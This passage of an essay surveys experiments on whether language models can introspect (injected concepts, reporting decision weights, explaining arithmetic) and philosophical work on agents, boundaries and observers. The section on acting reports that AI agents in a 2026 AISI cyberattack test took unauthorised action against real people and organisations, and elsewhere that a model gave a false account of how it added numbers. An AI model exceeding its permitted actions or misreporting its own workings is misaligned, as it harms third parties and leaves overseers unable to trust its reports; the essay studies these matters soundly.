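| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |

A learned theory of how models behave can't explain the detections, because a model can't use it to work out which trials contain an injection. But it may explain much of what the models report after a detection. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something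 is unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then make up the rest, as people sometimes do. Lindsey similarly warns that Claude may be making it up when it describes an injected thought as "overly intense".

Some of the detections may also be weaker evidence than they appear, because injections clearly make Qwen more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections in itself more often than that, so a real effect seems to remain.

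Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from an odd prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. Even when given the option of answering that someone had manipulated the text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be sensitive to anything irregular. This doesn't show that the models lack introspection, because a person might also notice a strange thought without knowing whether it came from something she had just read.

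### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces Gemma's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity inside the network. "Gate" features make the model answer no by default. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of injection and suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a hint about the concept helped models name it much more than it helped them detect it.

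The mechanism depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to continue text. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone didn't remove them.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided the problem of models that say yes too readily. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. A random guess would be right 11% of the time. The model got 89.6% right, even though it hadn't yet had the further training. When they altered a slightly later layer instead, its score dropped to 37.7%.

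A probe, a simple classifier trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations, was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the probe scored 98.3% while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. Even on an untrained network with random connections, the probe scored 37.2%.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that the alteration leaves a trace so easy to read that a model can report it without any general ability to inspect itself. Their result also raises a problem for Song and colleagues' test. The probe read the activations at layer 24 of 64, so an outsider could stop the model there and get a more reliable answer than the model's own report, with less computation. By the test's standard, the report may not count as introspection, even though it depends on an internal state that doesn't appear in the text. However, the probe needed 288 labelled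 examples, which the model did without. Under the test, the outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation, and it isn't clear whether someone with those examples would qualify.

Detecting an injection is somewhat like the burglar-alarm program's check, but that check relied on a model's predictions. The network might detect injections through a fixed sensitivity to unusual activations, which would need no prediction, so these experiments don't yet show that it has a self-model. Accurate reports alone probably can't settle whether it has one, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues, and researchers will need to find out how the network produces those reports.

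Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing a model keeping track of its own actions. He put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident, which an outsider could also have concluded from the text. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude must have been using something about its earlier activations. The experiment also shows how easily such a record can mislead a model, since Claude never chose the word.

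### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how much weight they give to different considerations when making decisions. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one type. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. They gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. An option's score was the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight, and the character chose the option with the higher score.

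Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −20 for quiet, leaving aside the other three attributes. A flat that rates 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet scores 72 − 4 = 68. One that rates 0.3 for light and 0.9 for quiet scores 24 − 18 = 6, so Macbeth chooses the first flat.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They estimated the weights the models had learned from new choices the models made, then asked the models, in separate conversations, to report those weights. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the ones that guided the models' choices.

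| Model | Before learning the choices | After learning the choices | After extra training in reporting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want a dark flat as a bright one, and a learned theory of people or of AI models would be little help in predicting them. The models also couldn't look back at their own choices, because each conversation started afresh. For the last column, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. This training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had.

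The reports are far from complete. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The models may also not be observing their decisions. Learning to choose bright flats may teach a model the fact "Macbeth likes light", which it can then repeat without observing the process that produces its choices. This would still give the model some epistemological access, because it could use the fact to predict its choices.

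Models can also misreport how they do simple tasks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

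The model's account describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it is wrong as a report of how the model added them. A theory learned from the training text explains the account completely, because that text contains many explanations of addition by people and none by a network that adds as this one does. Lindsey notes this kind of failure, and regards his results as evidence that models *can* report accurately on their internal states, though they usually don't. Such mistakes may be hard to correct by ordinary training, because checking the answer, 95, doesn't reveal that the explanation is false.

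### Seeing and acting

Language models that accept images can misperceive an image before they start to reason about it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests them on 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, and reports consistent weaknesses. The benchmark excludes ambiguous questions so that errors would reflect what a model failed to see rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

Reasoning can improve how a model interprets what it has received, but it can't restore a detail the model never picked up from the image. Similarly, more reasoning about the temperature of the window sill wouldn't have helped McCarthy's electric blanket. A model that could detect the limits of its own vision could at least flag doubtful answers or request a closer picture. The number of wrong answers doesn't show whether the models could do this. They could have learned from text that AI systems often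 miscount objects in pictures, and repeat this when asked, without being able to tell which of their own counts are wrong.

A model that carries out tasks on its own would also need to know how it tends to act. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an investigation into why this happened. A developer who asks a model in advance whether it would act this way may not get a reliable answer, because the model could have learned from text to say that it would never attack anyone, whatever it would actually do.

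Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to rely on models' answers about their own behaviour. On their two tests of whether agents followed a policy, the correlations between models' predictions and their actual behaviour were only 0.11 and 0.22, though the models had seen how each task began. This may be partly because long interactions are hard for anyone to forecast. To predict its own behaviour, a model would also need to know how much weight it gives to avoiding harm while pursuing a goal. Plunkett and colleagues measured such weights for choices between flats, but their models only had to choose an option, not carry out a plan.

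## The scientific study of agent and world together

Luger asks whether the interaction between an agent and its world can be studied scientifically. The scientist who studies it is also an agent, and sees it through her own schemata. A biologist may describe an animal's movement as exploring, fleeing or going home, and each of these words adds something to what she saw. She needs a way to tell which parts of her description come from the animal, which from its surroundings and which from herself.

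### Simon's ant

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Herbert Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. Its path bends around pebbles and slants up steep slopes. Someone who saw only a sketch of the path might mistake it for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing against the wind. Simon argues that the path is complicated mainly because the beach is. The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with obstacles as it meets them.

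Simon presents this as an empirical hypothesis. To test it, a scientist would attribute a few simple rules to the ant, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, and see whether they account for its behaviour on this beach and similar ones. The great complexity of an ant's cells doesn't count against the hypothesis, which is only about how the ant behaves.

The scientist could also change the beach. On flat, bare ground, Simon's ant should walk straight home. Desert ants in Tunisia do roughly this after finding food on a salt pan, but their outward path winds across the same flat ground because they are searching. The shape of a path therefore doesn't show how much of it comes from the agent.

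In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let desert ants walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest, and those with shortened legs walked about 6. The distance home was the same for all of them, so the ants must have been measuring it by something like the number of steps.

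Simon then applies his hypothesis to people, with two qualifications. He limits it to thinking, and he prefers to treat a person's memory as part of the environment she adapts to. Whether people are simple therefore depends on where he draws the line between person and environment. A chess master remembers thousands of positions, which would seem to make her a complicated agent. If her memory belongs to the environment, she may be as simple as a beginner, but the two are then in very different environments, even at the same board.

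### Whose description is it?

An observer who describes a pattern in an agent's behaviour may wrongly assume that the agent contains that description and acts on it. This mistake underlies what *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (Clancey, 1989) calls the frame-of-reference problem. For example, an observer might say that Simon's ant avoids pebbles, but the ant may have no representation of pebbles, only a tendency to turn when something blocks its front legs.

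Clancey asks whether a representation belongs to the robot, its designer or the observer. One of his examples is AARON, a program that the artist Harold Cohen wrote to draw people in gardens. AARON follows simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough space on the page. It doesn't plan the details of a drawing in advance or keep a picture of the whole. Viewers see figures standing in front of one another in a three-dimensional space, but this depth is part of how they describe the drawing, not part of the program's rules.

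The designer's description can also be missing from the machine. Stanley Rosenschein specified how a robot's internal states should relate to its surroundings, then converted the specification into a circuit. A designer might write that a certain wire carries a current only when the door ahead is open. The circuit could satisfy this without containing anything that means "door". Clancey adds that the designer's concepts still shape the circuit, since the designer decided that doors matter. He suggests that such robots react to their sensors but don't perceive, because they never form new ways of seeing the world.

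Some of an observer's descriptions of an agent match the mechanism inside it, but it is a mistake to assume a match without testing for it. A robot that plans its route from a stored map contains something very like what an observer would call its knowledge of the building, and the network that learned Othello turned out to contain a representation of the board.

### Markov blankets

A scientist has to decide where an agent ends before she can ask what is inside it. In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues imagine a world made up of two agents, Alice and Bob. If a theorist moves the boundary between them, some of Alice's inputs become internal events, but the pair's behaviour stays the same. Alice and Bob can't find the boundary themselves, because that would require a view of both of them from outside.

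Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary statistically, using a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else irrelevant to predicting it. If X is the variable, B its blanket and R all the remaining variables, then

P(X | B, R) = P(X | B)

In a Bayesian network, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm that detects movement. A burglar or a cat can cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner if they hear the alarm, though John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

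The movement's Markov blanket consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm has rung, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely. Someone who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about the movement from a call from Gloria.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use the same idea to define the boundary of an organism. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) divides an agent and its environment into external, sensory, active and internal states. The external and internal states influence each other only through the sensory and active ones, which form the blanket. In a simple organism, the blanket might be the cell surface, with receptors as sensory states and molecular transporters as active ones. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that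 a cell ceases to exist if its blanket breaks down, that blankets contain smaller blankets, and that an organism's outermost blanket may include parts of its surroundings.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model used to make inferences, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that getting from the first to the second takes extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't establish.

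Their example shows the difference. The alarm's blanket includes John's tinnitus, because both the alarm and the tinnitus can make him phone. But nobody would say that John's ears are part of the alarm's boundary. If a modeller adds a variable for the sound of the alarm, which the neighbours respond to, the blanket shrinks to the movement, the surge and the sound, even though nothing in the house has changed.

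Bruineberg and colleagues' article drew more than 30 commentaries, which disagree widely:

- Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, reject the charge and defend a realist view of the structure that such models describe.
- Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but think there is a continuum between useful tools and real boundaries.
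- *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't do the work that their supporters want.
- *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.
- *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent must represent its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

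The last of these makes the boundary part of the agent's self-model as well as the scientist's theory, and the boundary may differ between the two. For example, a robot might count its gripper as part of itself while an engineer treats the gripper as a tool.

A proposed boundary between agent and world is testable once someone has chosen the variables. Suppose engineers claim that a robot's memory and the room affect each other only through its cameras and motors. If a magnet in the room can alter the memory directly, the engineers are wrong. Researchers can use such a test to rule out a boundary, but not to choose between boundaries that pass.

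### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

The boundary is only one of the choices an observer makes in deciding whether something is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a definition on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Their argument has five steps:

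1. Most agents have several plausible boundaries. A person's stick may count as part of her or as part of her environment. Similarly, an engineer might count a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
2. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer uses. A bird seems to cause its own flapping, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down doesn't seem to cause its own fall. But a formal test for this can give different answers when someone chooses different variables.
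3. Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees might have the goal of setting 20 degrees. An observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
4. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A thermostat adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.
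5. Therefore, whether a system has agency depends on these four choices, which together make up a reference frame.

The thermostat is enough to support the conclusion, because one can change the fourth choice while keeping the first three fixed. The conclusion is less secure for other systems, since the choices may not combine freely. For example, a rock might be the source of its own motion only if the boundary includes the hill and the Earth beneath it. But then the system may have no inputs left to adapt to, in which case the rock would fail the definition in every frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

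Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and agree on the result. Abel and colleagues don't yet have rules for converting between their frames. They do mention a possible way of choosing between them, based on Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as having goals when this helps us predict it. For example, assuming that a working thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees helps us predict what it will do when a window opens. Assuming that a rock wants to roll downhill doesn't improve our predictions, because we can already predict its motion from gravity.

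### Asking people about themselves

Scientists who study people can ask them why they acted as they did, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that the answers are often wrong. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

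In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named examples from various categories. Pairs such as "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across the whole set, such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect.

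Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour using general theories of why people do things. In one study, students judged a job applicant and reported what had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had not made the judgements, and for three of the four judgements they had little relation to the actual influences. Language models have a similar problem when they predict their own behaviour no better than they predict the behaviour of AI agents in general.

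Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that effects like these show up only when someone compares many people. Each shopper chose once, so she couldn't make that comparison. She may also have been correct that the pair on the right felt best to her, and mistaken only about why.

In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained that verbal reports are more reliable when people describe what they are attending to, either during a task or just after it. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud can usually say which numbers she is working with. But if an investigator asks her for a cause she never attended to, or for a general account of how she solves problems, she has to infer an answer. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, though it slowed them down. Asking people to explain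 themselves did change their performance, so such questions alter what the investigator is trying to observe.

Dennett's method of "heterophenomenology" uses people's reports without assuming that they are true. The investigator records what a person says, interprets it as an account of how things seem to her, then looks for what caused her to say it. If a shopper says the stockings on the right are smoother, the investigator accepts that they seem smoother to her, but treats whether they are smoother and why they seem so as separate questions. Critics object that the method studies beliefs about experiences rather than the experiences themselves, but this matters less for epistemological access, which concerns how people perceive and interpret.

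Dennett extended the method to machines. He imagined asking Shakey, an early robot that could push boxes, how it told boxes from pyramids. Depending on how its designers had connected its speech to its vision, it might answer that it scanned long strings of 0s and 1s, that it drew outlines in its mind's eye, or that some things just looked boxy. An investigator could treat any of these answers as data, but would have to examine Shakey's vision program to find out whether the answer described what the robot did.

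### The scientist is in the world too

*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) considers what a scientist can know if she is part of the world she observes. She can't observe anything without interacting with it. Recording one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At body temperature that is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so classical physicists could ignore it.

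Fields treats whatever she studies as a black box, a system she can know only through a finite record of inputs and outputs. Engineers usually assume that a black box on a workbench is separate from everything else in the room. According to Fields, they can't prove it:

1. A box is separate from something else, such as the engineer's heartbeat, only if every state of the box is independent of it.
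2. To be certain of this, the engineer would have to know everything the box could ever do.
3. Moore's theorem shows that no finite series of tests can establish this.

Fields concludes that if the observable world contains a black box, the whole observable world is a black box too. The proof concerns what observers can establish, and the box may well be separate from the engineer's heartbeat even if she can't prove it. She can also test for particular connections. If she presses the buttons at random times and records her pulse, she can find out whether the box responds to her heartbeat in any way large enough to matter.

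It follows from Fields's argument that an embedded observer may not take certain things as proven:

- that an object has the boundary she gives it
- that two observers who agree are observing the same system
- that a signal is a message from another observer
- that a clock or ruler gives her a standard that needs no interpretation
- that she knows her own complete state

She may still adopt all of these as working hypotheses, and Fields accepts that they can be useful for prediction. He also denies that observers see only what they want to see, because a black box can always surprise them.

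Fields holds that an observer can't observe anything without prior structure, which Luger calls a schema. To recognise her coffee cup, she has to treat some of its properties as fixed, such as its size and shape, and let others vary, such as where it is and whether it is full. If every property could vary, she couldn't tell a cup that had changed from a different cup. A scientist therefore can't remove her schemata to get a neutral view of agent and world, but she can find out where they fail.

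How much a researcher's place in the world matters depends on what she is studying. She can leave the room to see whether a laboratory robot behaves differently without her, but she can't remove herself from the process when she is studying how she herself interprets evidence.

### A sufficient model and the actual mechanism

Luger presents his Bayesian account as sufficient, meaning that a system built this way could come to know the world as people do. He doesn't claim that the brain works this way. He also says that the account is falsifiable, but this is harder to establish for a claim of sufficiency, because if one Bayesian model fails to reproduce what people do, another might succeed.

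If a modeller can choose an agent's prior after seeing what the agent does, almost nothing the agent does could refute a Bayesian account of its behaviour. Suppose that a homeowner calls the police every time her alarm rings, although a prior burglary probability of 0.001 makes the probability of a burglary given a ring only 8.7%. Her calls seem to count against a Bayesian account, but the modeller could suppose that her prior is 0.1, which raises the probability given a ring to about 91%.

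An experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks in 2002 avoided this problem. People judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. Ernst and Banks first measured how much people's judgements varied with each sense alone. If the standard deviations are σ₁ for sight and σ₂ for touch, and neither height is more likely beforehand, a Bayesian observer who uses both senses should give sight a weight of

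w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If σ₁ is 3 mm and σ₂ is 6 mm, w is 0.8. When sight indicates 50 mm and touch 60 mm, the observer should judge the ridge to be 52 mm high. Ernst and Banks made the visual image noisier, and people relied more on touch, about as much as the formula predicted. The prediction would have failed if people had always relied only on sight.

A specific Bayesian model is falsifiable if researchers fix its assumptions in advance. Luger's account as a whole is more like a research programme. No single experiment could refute it, but scientists might abandon it if its models kept failing.

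A successful prediction also doesn't show that the brain applies Bayes' rule, since another mechanism could give the same weights, just as Anderson's descriptions could mimic pictures. Colombo and Seriès, in *Bayes in the Brain*, argue that Bayesian models in neuroscience are useful for predicting and organising data but don't yet describe mechanisms. The philosopher Arnon Levy argues that these models can't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards, because the models rely on approximations. If an approximate method fits the data, the data support that method, which may depart from Bayes' rule.

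A Bayesian model can still be a good place to start. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. In *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, Zednik and Jäkel (2014) think Bayesian models are most promising when researchers begin with the problem and work down to the steps and the parts.

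### How to refute a claim about a self-model

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a self-model by intervening separately on its world, its sensor and its internal state. Suppose a robot measures distances with a laser and has learned to stop 2 metres from any wall. Its engineers find a number in its memory that seems to track the laser's error, and they claim that the robot uses this number as a model of its laser. Two rival explanations are that the robot only updates its map of the room, and that it attributes every unexpected reading to laser error.

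Before each trial, the robot looks at three familiar walls whose positions are on its map. It then drives towards a wall it has never seen. The researchers make one of three changes beforehand:

- *World:* they move one of the familiar walls a metre closer.
- *Sensor:* they subtract a metre from every laser reading.
- *Internal state:* they set the number to mean "readings are a metre too short", and hold it there during the trial.

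The table shows how far from the new wall each kind of robot should stop.

| Change | Uses the number to model its laser | Only updates its map | Blames the laser for every surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| World | 2 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Sensor | 2 m | 3 m | 2 m |
| Internal state | 1 m | 2 m | 1 m |

A robot that models its laser should notice that all three familiar walls seem a metre too close, conclude that the laser is wrong, and correct for it. A robot that only updates its map will move all three walls on the map and stop a metre too early at the new wall. A robot that attributes every mismatch to its laser will adjust the readings of an accurate laser after the researchers move a single wall, and stop a metre too late.

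The engineers' claim is false if the robot stops at 3 metres after the change to its sensor, or at 2 metres after the change to its internal state. The second result would mean that the number tracks the laser's error but doesn't affect how far the robot drives. As a control, the researchers should also change an unrelated number by the same amount and check that the stopping point doesn't move by a metre.

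Even a robot that passes might only be adding a correction to its readings. A self-model also has to predict, so the researchers should check what reading the robot expects. After the change to its internal state, a robot 4 metres from a familiar wall should expect a reading of 3 metres and detect a mismatch when it gets 4. If the robot can talk, the researchers can also ask whether its laser is working and compare the answer with where it stops.

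Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue that a system generally can't check its self-model against observations, but here the researchers check it from outside. Their own schemata still affect the experiment. They chose to look for walls, lasers and map updates, and a different mechanism might produce the same results in all four conditions. They might also disagree about the boundary. A researcher who counts the laser as part of the environment will say that the number belongs to the robot's world model, but she will still predict the same stopping distances. If the robot stops at 2.5 metres after its sensor is changed, all three explanations are wrong, wherever the researchers draw the boundary.
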